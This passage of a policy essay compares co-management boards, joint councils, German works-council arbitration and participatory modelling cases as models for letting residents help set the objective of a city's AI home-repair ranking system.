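The Nunavik process, as the Federal Court of Appeal described it, has no such deadline. The minister took ten months to answer the boards' final decision and missed a date her officials had promised. The power to vary a decision is therefore probably stronger in Nunavik than under many of the arrangements White studied.

### Do boards ask only for what they expect to get?

Ministers might also refuse few proposals because boards avoid proposing anything a minister would refuse. The power to refuse could then shape every decision, even if ministers hardly ever use it.

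Some evidence points against this. In the mid-1990s, the Nunavut board recommended letting Inuit hunt one bowhead whale. The federal government had not approved such a hunt for nearly two decades and came under international pressure to refuse, but it accepted the recommendation. White writes that governments have let other recommendations stand that they would have preferred to overturn. The Nunavik board and its Cree counterpart also repeated their figure of 28 bears after two governments told them it was too high.

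But these cases became well known because the boards stood firm. A board that backs down leaves much less evidence of the disagreement. In Nunavik, the initial decision is confidential. If the boards had lowered their figure to 23 after the first rejection, the minister would have accepted their final decision, and anyone counting refusals would have counted the case as a success for the boards.

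Some board members also have reason to avoid decisions the government would dislike. Governments appoint some of their own employees to boards, and White cites a review in which one of them faced "career-threatening pressures" after a joint body reached a decision his managers disliked. After the polar bear decision, the minister promised that her department's advisers would raise concerns with the boards earlier. This would give the boards a chance to answer objections, as Makivik wanted, but they would also learn what to leave out of their decisions to avoid those objections.

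Ministers may also have their own reasons to accept a board's decision. White quotes another researcher, Peter Usher, who suspected that ministers liked one caribou board because it took responsibility for difficult decisions. Accepting a board's decisions for that reason shows that the board is useful to ministers, but it doesn't show that the board has power over them.

The boards probably do have real influence, since governments have accepted recommendations they disliked. Local people seem to agree. In a review five years after the Nunavut agreement, all 14 officials of local hunters' organisations who answered said they had more control over wildlife decisions than before. But the refusal rate doesn't measure how much the boards give up in advance. To find out, researchers would need to compare boards' early drafts with their final decisions and ask members what they had dropped. A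 residents' council that reviews an AI system could make this comparison easier by publishing its first proposal before the department responds.

### Deciding jointly on Haida Gwaii

Haida Gwaii is a group of about 150 islands off the coast of British Columbia, with valuable old cedar and spruce forests. The Chief Forester used to set the *allowable annual cut*, the most timber that companies may harvest there in a year. After the Haida Nation and the province signed an agreement in December 2009, a provincial Act gave a joint council the power to set the overall limit. According to Land Portal's summary of the Act, each side appoints two members and they jointly appoint a chair.

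In 2012 the council set its first annual logging limit at 929,000 cubic metres. This was the first time anyone other than the Chief Forester had set such a limit in British Columbia, according to the B.C. government (2012). The Haida Gwaii Observer's *Annual allowable cut announced Wednesday afternoon* reported that the new limit was 48% below the earlier ones. In 2020 the council lowered it to 804,000 cubic metres. Coast Funds' *New Annual Allowable Cut Determined through Haida Nation and Province of B.C* reports that the council's members agreed on the 2020 limit by consensus after more than three years of gathering and analysing data.

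These decisions show that a body with equal numbers from each side can agree on a specific limit, even one that costs the logging industry a great deal. They are weaker evidence of how such a body handles disagreement, because the two sides may have settled their hardest arguments before the council met. They had already negotiated a land-use plan for the islands, and a Haida member of the council said that the 2012 cut reflected it. If the four appointed members split two against two, the outcome would depend on the chair, whom neither side can choose alone.

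The province also has a later say, because after the council sets one figure for the islands, the province's Chief Forester sets a limit for each of the three main logging areas. In 2020 those limits were 398,000, 99,000 and 279,000 cubic metres (B.C. government, 2020). Their total of 776,000 is 28,000 below the council's figure. The province didn't necessarily overrule the council, because the council's figure may also cover forest outside the three areas.

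The largest area's limit has since fallen to 272,061. The B.C. government's *Haida Gwaii TSA* page attributes the drop to a new First Nations woodland licence, so the timber has probably moved to a different kind of tenure. The lower limit was still in force in July 2026, according to the B.C. Ministry of Forests' *TSA AAC, Apportionment and Commitments* (2026).

A joint decision about an AI system could leave out a similar step. A city and its residents' council might agree that the repair list should rank homes by safety, but department managers alone would then choose the score at which a home counts as unsafe. The residents would share control of the objective but have no say in that score, which could determine which families get help.

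### Arbitration in German workplaces

A German *works council* is a body that employees elect to represent them at their workplace. On the subjects listed in Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, it has a right of *co-determination*, which means that the employer needs its agreement. One of these subjects is whether and how the employer may use technology "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of its staff (English translation published by the legal database juris).

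The rule covers more than cameras and time clocks. In *Die Letztentscheidung muss zwingend ein Mensch treffen* (2026), an interview in Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht, an employment lawyer explains that it also applies to AI tools for choosing job applicants, because they are objectively capable of monitoring employees.

If the employer and the works council cannot agree, either of them can take the dispute to a *conciliation committee*:

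1. Each side appoints the same number of members, and together they choose an independent chair. If they can't agree on a chair, a labour court appoints one.
2. The committee hears both sides and votes without the chair.
3. If the vote is tied, the members discuss the matter again and the chair joins a second vote.
4. The majority's decision replaces the agreement that the two sides failed to reach.

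Neither side can block the process by staying away, because the remaining members may decide without it. The committee must consider the interests of both the business and the employees. Either side then has two weeks to challenge the decision in court on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers.

The committee can approve a tool that the works council opposes, just as it can impose conditions that the employer opposes. "Veto" is therefore too strong a word for the works council's power, although the CHRO Association, a group for human-resources executives, tells companies in *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) that works councils hold "a veto, not just a voice".

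The law also makes the employer pay for much of this, including the committee's costs. Since 2021, when lawmakers first wrote AI into the Act, a works council that has to assess an AI system no longer needs to prove that it needs an expert. The two sides must still agree on the expert and the cost, according to *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. If they can't agree, the works council can go to a labour court. Bitkom adds that the employer must hand over existing relevant documents but does not have to create new ones. That could be a serious gap if a vendor has never documented how its model weighs each factor.

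### Has arbitration worked for AI?

Most of the available evidence comes from people who advise employers. The law firm Covington warns in *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) that a works council left out of a project can start conciliation over whether, and on what conditions, the employer may use an AI tool, which often delays the project substantially. The CHRO Association reports higher acceptance and smoother work where works councils help introduce AI, though companies that already get on well with their works council may be the ones that involve it early. Neither source reports how often conciliation has changed or stopped an AI system, so its effect on the systems themselves is unclear.

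Parties also go to court over what the committee may decide. GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* describes a works council that challenged a conciliation agreement because it contained no rules on data protection. A regional court in Hesse upheld the agreement and found that works councils have no mandatory say over data protection. In another case, described in Bird & Bird's *Germany*, a Cologne court set up a committee to deal with a system for recording working hours. The parties disputed which employee body had the right to negotiate, and the court left that question to the committee in the first instance. The upper house of Germany's parliament has since asked for stronger works council rights over employee data, particularly because of AI, according to heise online's *Digitalization & AI*.

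A works council also represents only employees. Bitkom notes that the council must approve an employer's guidelines for selecting new staff, even when the employer uses AI to draw them up. But rejected applicants, the affected non-users here, can't vote for its members. Those members may care about fair hiring, but they may also prefer guidelines that favour existing employees.

### Who gains from delay?

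A tie-breaking rule also has to cover the period before a decision, because the side that is content with the current situation can wait, which puts pressure on the other side to compromise.

| Arrangement | What applies during the disagreement | Who may gain from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Northern boards with a deadline | The board's recommendation takes effect if the minister does not object in time | The board |
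| Nunavik polar bears | Hunters followed voluntary limits, with no enforceable quota until the minister decided | Hunters who expect a stricter quota |
| Haida Gwaii | The 2012 cut stayed in place until 2020 | Whoever prefers the old cut |
| German workplaces | The terms of an expired agreement continue, and a dispute can hold up a new tool | Employees who distrust the new tool |

In the flooded city, the department would gain from delay if the existing ranking kept running during a dispute, since it could keep paying for repairs by its own list until the money ran out. If the ranking stopped, households near the top would lose out and might turn against the residents' council. Bitkom suggests a compromise for employers whose talks have stalled, in which the works council temporarily tolerates the tool in return for the right to audit it. The city could similarly keep the ranking running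 while the residents' council inspects its outputs, and hold back part of the fund for homes that the final decision moves up.

The Canadian rule would probably give a residents' council less influence than it gives the northern boards. Ministers rarely overrule those boards, partly because the constitution protects the treaties behind them and a refusal is politically damaging. A housing department that overruled the residents of a few flooded streets might face almost no political consequences, so it could use its power to vary decisions much more often. A deadline and a duty to give honest reasons would help, but neither would make a refusal politically damaging.

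Arbitration depends less on political strength. German law forbids works councils to strike against the employer, but gives them a committee whose decisions can bind the employer. Employees also have other leverage, including their unions, so the comparison with flooded households is imperfect. A city that copied this arrangement would need a law listing which parts of the objective the committee may decide, and someone other than the residents to fund it. Even then, the committee probably couldn't remove the national government's rule that only owners with a registered title qualify. German works councils likewise have no co-determination rights under section 87 where legislation has already settled the matter.

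## Can people who are not modellers change a formal model and its goals?

If the flooded city gave its residents' council a vote on the repair system's objective, the council would still have to express what it wanted in a form that software could use. Participatory modelling, in which researchers have for decades built simulations of rivers, pastures and fisheries with people who depend on them, gives some idea of how that might work. In some of these projects, people with no modelling experience changed which questions a model could be used to answer, or proposed the goals that officials tested a rule against. In the three cases examined most closely here, officials kept the final decision.

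### Which steps fix the goal

Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) list seven components of participatory modelling in a typical order. The components include setting goals, formulating the model, checking it against data and applying it to a decision. They note that any one participant is unlikely to be involved in all seven.

| Step | What happens | What participants can usually change |
| --- | --- | --- |
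| Choosing participants | Researchers or officials invite people, or advertise | Little, though this step determines whose goals anyone will hear |
| Framing the problem | The group discusses what is wrong and what the model should cover | The goal, including whether the model addresses the right problem |
| Setting goals and measures | The group names the results it wants and how to measure them | The goal |
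| Building | Modellers write equations and estimate quantities | Mostly data and corrections |
| Testing | Modellers check the results, and participants look for errors | Facts and assumptions, and sometimes the structure |
| Using the model | The group compares options and makes recommendations | The choice of option, or the goal if there is time to start again |

*Coproducing flood risk knowledge* (Landström, Whatmore and colleagues, 2011) describes a river-basin project in Portugal that followed this pattern. Fifty-seven representatives of interested groups came to a first workshop to define the problem. Seventeen people came to the second and sketched a simulation with 91 variables. The researchers then collected data, wrote the equations, set the numbers in them and tested the model without the participants. Twenty people came to the third workshop, where they ran policy scenarios and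 drafted recommendations.

The participants had the most influence over the goal at the first workshop, before they had seen what the model could do. By the third, participants who wanted to change how the model represented farming, for example, would have had to ask the researchers to redo months of work.

van Uffelen, ten Caat and colleagues (2026), in *How to build a campfire*, argue that decision-makers and citizens should jointly determine a model's scope, question and purpose. They tried this in a neighbourhood of Utrecht, in the Netherlands, that has to change how it heats its homes. Their process starts with disputes about fairness and builds the model around them. They also acknowledge that the choice of model depends on the available data and expertise, and that an established model can carry more authority than a new one. An agency that wants to keep its existing software could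 use the same argument.

The Utrecht team warns against "participation washing", in which officials defend a result by pointing out that people took part. Participants can be misinformed or self-interested, and people who live elsewhere or are not yet born cannot attend. These problems are a good reason to examine what a group wants before building it into a model, but an operator could also cite them to dismiss any request it dislikes.

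Language models may make it easier for non-modellers to build models. Pei and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to turn plain descriptions of two hypothetical problems, a polluted lake and an electricity market, into working simulations. The results were acceptable after a few rounds of human correction. No community took part in this test, and someone still has to check that the program uses the right quantity to represent a wish such as "keep the lake clean".

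### Role-play and group diagrams

*Companion modelling* combines simulation with fieldwork and often with role-playing games. In a game about grazing, players might decide where to take their animals while a computer calculates how much grass remains. In *Cormas*, Zaitsev, Vendel and Delay (2023) describe a cycle in which researchers build a model, discuss it with local people, revise it and return to the field. Their software lets a group inspect any cow or patch of land in the simulation, go back to an earlier moment and try a different choice. A herder who thinks the simulated cows behave wrongly can therefore point to the moment it happens.

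Researchers can still end up choosing the question. Zaitsev and colleagues spent 40 days in the Ferlo region of Senegal and conducted 45 interviews with local farmers, herders and officials. People complained of declining trust between villages, conflict with nomadic herders and poor management of shared land. The researchers turned these complaints into questions about the best scale for managing land and how to group villages, which they planned to explore later with a model. Their list of interviewees does not mention the nomadic herders whom locals blamed. A model built from those interviews alone could represent the nomads as a problem to manage, even though they also need the grass.

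In *group model building*, a facilitator helps a group draw a diagram of what causes what, including loops in which an effect feeds back into its cause. Modellers can then turn the diagram into a simulation, much as they did in Portugal. The groups are often managers or officials. Unlike people who only live with the result, they already have authority over the decision, so it can change when they change their minds.

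### Learning is easier to measure than a changed decision

Evaluations of group model building mostly measure how it affects participants. In a 2016 review that updated a 2002 one by Rouwette and colleagues, Scott, Cavana and Cameron found evidence that the method helps people learn, communicate and agree. They also called for more studies in real settings and for objective measures to supplement surveys.

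Learning and agreement are valuable, but a group can learn a great deal and agree on a new objective that the operator then ignores. Agencies also sometimes adopt ideas on which the group never fully agreed.

Changed decisions are harder to study because they can take years and have many causes. Researchers can hand out a questionnaire at the end of a workshop, but they can't easily find an identical fishery that had no workshop to use as a comparison. The main evidence is therefore case histories, which rarely establish what would have happened without the workshop.

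A fishery in south-eastern Australia is an encouraging example. In *An Integrated Approach Is Needed for Ecosystem Based Fisheries Management*, Fulton, Smith and colleagues (2014) simulated four ways of managing the fishery. A committee of managers, industry representatives and environmental groups approved the options, and a conservation society drew up one of them. A combination of quotas, gear rules and closed areas performed best overall, and the fishery adopted it. Fulton and colleagues report marked improvements afterwards. But everyone already agreed that the old arrangements were failing, so the fishery would probably have changed in some way without the model.

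### Ryedale: residents change the question

Pickering, a small market town in the Ryedale district of northern England, flooded repeatedly from 1999 onwards. A flood in June 2007 did about £7 million of damage. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, had proposed walls along the stream through the town, but the scheme did not go ahead because of its cost. Many residents no longer trusted the agency or its experts.

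In 2007, a team of university researchers with independent funding advertised for local people to study local flooding with them. Eight joined as individuals and did not claim to represent the town. Ryedale Flood Research Group's *Making Space for People* (2008) describes how residents and researchers met over about a year, bringing photographs, flood-damaged carpet and, in one case, a home-made film of plants choking the river.

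Landström and colleagues, who include the two flood modellers, explain that the pair arrived planning to adapt an existing model, CRUM2D, to study how land management could help more rain soak into the ground. At the second meeting, the group corrected the agency's flood maps from memory and marked places where something might hold the water back. The two ideas that stood out were building small dams, or *bunds*, upstream and clearing the river channel.

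CRUM2D could not represent bunds. The modellers had written a much simpler program as a teaching aid. It simulated an inch of rain falling on wet ground and traced where the water went. They extended it so that people could place bunds on a map. At the third meeting, residents and scientists used it on laptops to try bunds of different heights in different places, with a rough cost for each. The modellers then abandoned CRUM2D and developed the simple program instead. One of them said they had "let the science question be framed" by the group.

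Earlier consultants had considered storing water upstream and rejected it. According to the Ryedale group, their models could represent only a large reservoir, and they had placed it on a tributary that contributed little to floods in the town. The decision against upstream storage therefore depended partly on what the software could represent. Residents knew which tributary mattered. They also knew that a farmer had altered the stretch of river used to estimate the size of the 2007 flood, which settled the modellers' doubts about the new model. (How much knowledge of this kind a model can absorb is a separate problem.)

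Most but not all members thought upstream storage could work, and everyone thought it worth exploring. At the third meeting, members asked what would happen if a bund burst, a concern that later proved decisive.

### From the bund model to works on the ground

The group briefed the Environment Agency in June 2008. The government was then looking for projects to demonstrate new ways of reducing floods, and in 2009 it chose one at Pickering, Slowing the Flow. In Ryedale Flood Research Group's *News & Events*, an agency manager calls the group's research "very much a catalyst" for the bid and says its model brought significant savings. The manager's statement is better evidence of influence than a participant survey because it comes from the organisation that changed course, but it was published by the group whose success it describes.

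What the agency built was quite different from what the group had modelled. Forest Research's *Report on the Development of the Large Flood Storage Bund* (2015) gives the history:

1. The agency designed two bunds, at an estimated cost of £1.15 million, and expected to start work in June 2011.
2. New modelling showed that a burst bund would endanger the public. Safety rules then required the bunds to withstand a 1-in-10,000-year flood, which raised the cost to £3.2 million.
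3. The agency went back to the group's idea of many smaller bunds, but found too few suitable sites, partly because of protected habitats.
4. Engineers studied a mixture of measures with fewer small bunds. They found that these might not hold enough water and would probably count as a chain of reservoirs, with the same expensive safety standards.
5. The partners settled on one large bund and explained the design to residents at a drop-in event in January 2013.

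The bund was 90% complete when rain stopped work in autumn 2014, and the builders expected to finish it the following summer. Its total cost was about £3.2 million, excluding future maintenance. *Slowing the Flow at Pickering* (Nisbet, Roe and colleagues, 2015) describes the other works, which included planting woodland and placing leaky wooden dams in streams. Its modelling predicted that the full set of measures would cut the town's chance of flooding in any year from 25% to 4% or less.

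After heavy rain at Christmas 2015, the partnership that ran the project compared the rainfall and river flows with those of earlier storms and estimated that the works had cut the peak flow by 15–20%. Nobody could measure what the river would have done without the works. Forest Research's *Slowing the Flow at Pickering* concludes, with fairly high certainty, that the reduction kept water out of a few homes and the town's museum. The partnership's chairman said in *Slowing the Flow scheme helped avoid Christmas flooding* (2016) that the storm had not fully tested the measures and that they would not prevent a flood on the scale of 2007. An analysis of an earlier near-flood, in November 2012, was inconclusive, although residents believed the first measures had helped.

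About half of the 2015 reduction came from the large bund, which was the residents' idea. The rest came from woodland, small dams and other measures on the land, which were closer to what the modellers had first wanted to study. The woodland measures were better value, with an estimated benefit of 5.6 times their cost, compared with 1.3 for the bund.

The eight residents had no formal power, but they redirected the scientists' work and reopened an option that officials had rejected. They did not change the agency's objective. A flood scheme still had to bring more benefit than it cost, and reservoir law still set the acceptable level of risk. When those constraints ruled out the small bunds, officials and engineers chose the replacement.

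### Herring: the public proposes the goals

Atlantic herring off New England are valuable as lobster bait and are eaten by tuna, seabirds and whales. The New England Fishery Management Council, the public body that manages the fishery, wanted a lasting rule for setting catch limits that accounted for these predators. It used *management strategy evaluation*, in which analysts simulate a fishery many times under different rules and see how well each rule meets a list of objectives.

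Such evaluations usually involve a small invited group. *Integrating management strategy evaluation into fisheries management*, by Feeney, Boelke and colleagues, describes how the council opened this one to anyone. In May 2016, 64 people came to a two-day workshop, including herring and tuna fishers, lobstermen, environmental groups and whale-watching businesses. They proposed objectives, ways of measuring them and types of rule to test. The council's managers attended but had instructions to listen.

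The managers later approved the objectives, measures and initial range of rules from the workshop. The analysts reported results for every approved measure, even those they expected to be uninformative, so they did not quietly drop the public's criteria. In Arnstein's terms the process was still consultation, because the managers could have rejected the workshop's proposals.

One family of rules had three adjustable numbers. Deroba, Gaichas and colleagues, in *The dream and the reality*, give the formula. Let *B* be the estimated weight of herring old enough to spawn. Above an upper threshold *U*, the fishery may operate at its maximum rate. Below a lower threshold *L*, fishing stops. In between, the permitted rate is

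$$F = p \cdot F_{MSY} \cdot \frac{B - L}{U - L}$$

where $F_{MSY}$ is the fishing rate that gives the largest sustainable catch over time, and *p* is the fraction of it that managers will allow. A lower *p* leaves more fish for predators in good years. A higher *U* makes the rule cautious sooner when the stock declines.

Participants also raised doubts about the science, such as how fast herring grow and whether official surveys overestimate the stock. The analysts built eight versions of the simulated fishery to cover some of these doubts, including versions in which the official estimate was 60% too high. Rules that kept catches steady gave lower yields than the best of the other rules and were worse for terns, which are seabirds that eat herring. Overall, the choice of rule had little effect on the simulated predators.

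Those predators were dogfish, bluefin tuna and terns. Whales were not included, although whale-watching businesses had attended the workshops. The council wanted results within a year, which limited what the analysts could build. Even when people can add a goal to the list, the model may be unable to represent it.

By the second workshop, in December 2016, the analysts had tested 5,460 rules. The 65 people who came were supposed to help reduce these to a manageable number, but they ran out of time, and the council's deadlines left no room for a third workshop. Only about half of them had attended the first one. The managers narrowed the list themselves, with advice from their committees and through public meetings. The public therefore had most influence over the objectives and least over how to trade one off against another, which is where a rule favours some people over others. (Methods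 for combining such judgements exist, but they take time too.)

### The rule the council adopted

The new rule took effect in 2021. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Amendment 8 to the Atlantic Herring Fishery Management Plan* (2021), it limits fishing to 80% of the maximum-sustainable-yield rate when herring are plentiful and lowers the limit when they are scarce. The limit starts to fall when the spawning stock drops below 50% of the size that would support the largest sustainable catch, according to a notice in the Federal Register. If the limit fell steadily and reached zero at 10%, a stock at 30% would be halfway between the two, so the permitted rate would be 40% of the maximum-sustainable-yield rate.

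The same amendment banned midwater trawling, a way of catching herring in bulk, in inshore waters from Canada to Connecticut. Some participants had worried that intensive fishing in one place left nothing for local predators. An overall catch limit cannot solve that, because it does not control where boats fish. The council had handled the issue separately from the simulations.

Before the rule became law, a June 2020 assessment found that herring were overfished and that the number of young fish was at historic lows (Federal Register, 2021). NOAA Fisheries (2021) then cut catch limits by 40% for that year, in line with the council's harvest policy. The rule did not cause the decline, which came first. But by the time the rule became law, nearly five years had passed since the public proposed its objectives, and the fishery had changed.

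The workshops' evaluation forms show how little surveys reveal about influence. Only 15 people returned a form after the first workshop and 19 after the second. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave 4.1 and then 4.5 to the statement that they'd had enough opportunity to contribute, but 3.3 and 3.2 to the statement that the workshop had achieved its goals. The forms had no question about whether participants' views had affected the rule, and nobody could have known that in 2016.

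### Lake Ontario: a rule with an override

A dam on the St Lawrence River controls how much water leaves Lake Ontario. Since January 2017, the release has followed a rule called Plan 2014, adopted by the International Joint Commission, through which Canada and the United States manage shared waters. The plan grew out of a long study in which modellers worked with shoreline residents, shipping companies, hydropower producers, boaters and environmental groups. The previous rule had kept the lake's level within a narrow range, which damaged coastal wetlands. Plan 2014 lets the level vary more naturally, which adds some risk to shoreline property.

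Severe floods followed in the spring of 2017 and in 2019. Many shoreline residents blamed the new plan, but the commission's analysts attributed the flooding to exceptional rain and inflows and concluded that the old rule would not have prevented it. The analysts are probably right about the main cause, but residents could have checked the claim about the old rule only by running that rule through a model with the same weather and trusting the model.

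Plan 2014 also includes a kind of override. When the water passes certain trigger levels, the board that manages the dam may depart from the formula, as it did in both floods. Agreeing on the triggers beforehand avoids arguments during an emergency about whether the situation is exceptional. But the power belongs to the board, which the commission appoints. Flooded residents can ask the board to release more water, and people downstream around Montreal, whom a larger release could flood, can ask it to release less. The commission began a review of the plan after the 2019 flood.

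### From a catch rule to a ranking system

A catch rule has the same parts as the objective of an AI system. The estimated stock is a proxy for the health of the sea, the two thresholds turn that estimate into action, and the fraction *p* reflects how much catch people will give up for safety. A fisher with no mathematical training can see that raising the upper threshold means smaller catches when the stock is low. The herring workshops also suggest a procedure for the flooded city. Residents would name the results they care about, and analysts would report how each possible ranking performs on all of them.

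This would be easier for homes than for herring in one respect. The department could compare two rankings by running both on last year's applications and showing the council which homes move up or down, while analysts comparing two catch rules have to simulate years of births, deaths and fishing. The council would then see who gets the money, but somebody would have to visit the homes to find out whether the repairs kept people safe.

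A *learned model*, whose weights come from training on past cases, is harder to question than a catch rule. The effect of one weight can depend on many others, so the council could not simply ask for one weight to be raised. To switch the target from repair cost to safety, the department would need records of which past homes were unsafe, and retraining could change every weight. If inspectors had looked less carefully at foundations in poorer streets, the new model could learn to score homes there as safe, even though nobody had chosen that goal or written it into the program.

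The council could still control the target, the constraints and the thresholds, and judge the weights by their results. The modellers could also replace the complicated model with one simple enough for residents to use, as happened in Ryedale. But the Ryedale modellers were academics whose grant allowed them to change direction. A vendor that sells the same ranking system to many cities has much less reason to rebuild it for one of them.

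Even a simple rule can depend on a complicated model. The herring workshops covered the catch rule but not the stock assessment it relies on, although Feeney and colleagues say best practice is to test the two together. If the assessment overestimates the number of fish, the rule allows too much fishing, however carefully the public chose its thresholds. A residents' council could make the same mistake by agreeing that homes with a danger score above 70 get repairs first, without checking whether the score underestimates the danger in older houses.

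## What do local people know that the data leave out?

An inspector's form may have a box for cracked walls but none for a drain that backs up whenever the river rises. Residents know about the drain, but if nobody records it, the repair ranking cannot account for it, however its weights or thresholds are changed. A residents' council that wants a better objective therefore also has to ask what the records omit and whether that information can be recorded at all.

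### Knowledge that is hard to write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, a person can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually cannot explain how. Polanyi had already written about such *tacit knowledge* in *Personal Knowledge* (1958).

Computers now recognise faces, although nobody wrote down the rules for them. They learned the patterns from labelled photographs. A learned model can imitate a skill that nobody can explain, as long as it has enough examples of right answers and the data contain what the skilled person notices. A caseworker who hears fear in a caller's voice may be using information that the agency's database does not contain.

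The political scientist James Scott was more interested in that second problem. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he used the Greek word *metis* for practical knowledge that people gain by working in one place. In one example, Native Americans advised European settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. The leaves respond to each year's local spring, while an almanac gives a fixed date.

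Scott contrasted metis with *legibility*, the standard records that let distant officials compare and govern many places. In his example, German foresters who cared mainly about timber replaced mixed woods with rows of a single species. The first crop grew well, but later ones did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared away plants and dead wood that kept the soil healthy. Pandey and Saxena use Scott's idea to explain why dissent goes missing from agencies' records of public participation.

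The oak-leaf rule is easy to write down once somebody asks for it. Much local knowledge is probably like this, and is missing from the data because the people who designed the form didn't know it mattered.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed sheep farmers there and described what followed in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992).

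The government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep in June and expected the ban to last three weeks. Its scientists had relied on research on clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it out of plants. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, the caesium kept returning to the grass and the sheep. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

The farmers could not have corrected the mistake about soil chemistry, but they could see problems with the advice that came with it. Officials suggested keeping lambs on the cleaner valley pasture, but farmers knew that valley grass was scarce and they would need it later. Officials also suggested feeding the sheep straw, which farmers said their sheep would not eat. Scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when penned,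 which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment without acknowledging the criticism.

Officials attributed the contamination to Chernobyl, but many farmers also suspected Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site that had a serious fire in 1957. According to Wynne, scientists later attributed only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl and the rest to other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were right to doubt the official explanation, but it took laboratory measurements to show how much of the caesium came from elsewhere.

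No form would have had a field for whether sheep eat straw, because the question arose only when someone proposed straw. Farmers could supply the answer only if they were present when officials made the plan and had the power to stop it. But a case history like this can't show how often local people are right, because researchers are more likely to write about experts' mistakes than farmers'.

### Ranking the poor in 640 Indonesian villages

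Many poor Indonesians work informally, so the government cannot check their incomes. By a World Bank estimate, an earlier cash programme missed 47% of the poor, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of protests over who was on the lists. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, worked with the government to compare three ways of choosing who receives a one-off payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. They took one neighbourhood from each of 640 villages and assigned it at random to one of the methods:

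1. In a *proxy means test*, officials recorded 49 facts about each household, such as its type of roof and whether it owned a motorbike. A formula fitted to earlier surveys turned these into a prediction of consumption per person, and the households with the lowest predictions were paid. On average, the formulas accounted for 48% of the variation in consumption.
2. In a *community ranking*, a facilitator hung a string across a room, with "poorest" at one end and "most well-off" at the other. He drew cards with household names in random order and asked villagers which household was better off, until every card had a place. He told them that the government would not interfere with the ranking.
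3. In a *hybrid*, villagers ranked everyone, and officials then surveyed the lowest-ranked households, one and a half times as many as there were payments. The formula decided which of them were paid.

The researchers had measured household consumption beforehand. They counted an error when a household below a poverty line of about $2 per person per day got nothing, or when a household above it was paid. The last two columns of the table show the average under the formula plus the estimated effect of each method.

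| Result | Formula | Community ranking | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Households wrongly paid or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households left out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Better-off households paid | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Complaints in each neighbourhood's comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Neighbourhood heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |

Every method missed more than half of the poor. The formula did about three points better overall, although the evidence for that gap is statistically weak. Most of the extra errors under community ranking involved households close to the poverty line. Villagers identified the very poorest about as well as the formula did, and possibly better. When Alatas and colleagues simulated a larger programme that paid about $10 a month, poverty fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with community ranking, a difference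 that chance could easily explain.

The differences in satisfaction were much larger. Villagers who had ranked their neighbours wanted fewer changes to the final list, and programme staff had less trouble handing out the money. People were just as satisfied where only a few local leaders had done the ranking, so taking part in person doesn't seem to be the reason. They may have been more satisfied because they knew the decision was local, or because they agreed with more of the names. The researchers found no sign that the leaders favoured their relatives.

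### Did the villagers make mistakes, or did they disagree about poverty?

Some of the villagers' errors were probably ordinary mistakes. Ranking took 1.7 hours on average, and the cards were in random order, so the researchers could check whether accuracy fell as people tired. Households ranked at the start were about 5.6 percentage points less likely to be misclassified than those ranked at the end, although this estimate is also uncertain. Villagers did slightly better than the formula early in the meeting.

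Villagers also knew things about consumption that the formula did not capture. In a private survey before the experiment, people ranked some of their neighbours, and these rankings helped to predict a household's consumption even after the researchers accounted for its formula score. Villagers' ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The researchers concluded that villagers had a different idea of poverty. They correlated each final ranking with four measures of who was poor. A correlation of 1 would mean identical order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

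| Measure of who is poor | Formula | Community ranking | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Neighbourhood head's ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Households' ratings of their own poverty | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The rankings by neighbours and neighbourhood heads are weaker evidence than they look. The same people, or people who talk to them, may have helped to produce the community ranking, so the rankings could share the same mistakes. Households' ratings of their own poverty are more convincing because each household reported on itself.

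The rankings also suggest what villagers cared about. In the neighbourhoods that used community ranking alone, they placed widows' households about 11 percentile points poorer than otherwise similar households with the same consumption per person. A widow may consume as much as a married couple this month but be in more trouble if she falls ill. Villagers treated large families as better off than their consumption per person implied, perhaps because large families share costs. They also ranked families related to local leaders as richer, possibly because those families could expect help in a crisis.

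If this interpretation is right, part of the 33% "error rate" is a disagreement about the objective. The government chose consumption as its measure, so villagers were less accurate by that measure whenever they put a widow first. Alatas and colleagues doubted that the small difference in poverty justified overruling the villagers.

### What happened when the stakes rose

A payment of $3 may be too small to fight over. In *Community Targeting at Scale*, Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues studied two larger programmes in Indonesia. In the first, the government randomly assigned villages to choose families using either a formula or community meetings. The payments were worth almost $1,000 over six years. In the second, a nationwide programme during the Covid-19 pandemic, village governments chose more than 8 million households without outside facilitators.

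Poorer households were more likely to be chosen in both programmes. Doubling a household's consumption cut its odds of selection by 68% in the first and 38% in the second, compared with 59% in the original experiment. The effect was smaller in the second programme partly because people already receiving other aid, including many of the poorest, were not eligible. Villagers again gave extra weight to widowhood, and this time also to recent illness.

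The households that communities chose consumed about 10% more in the first programme, and 13% more in the second, than those a formula would have picked. The nationwide comparison used a simulated formula with fresh, accurate data, which a real government would rarely have. In the randomised programme, people were again more satisfied with community selection. But they wanted about as many changes to the final list as people in the formula villages did, so the programme did not replicate the earlier finding about agreement with the names.

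### Where community selection did worse

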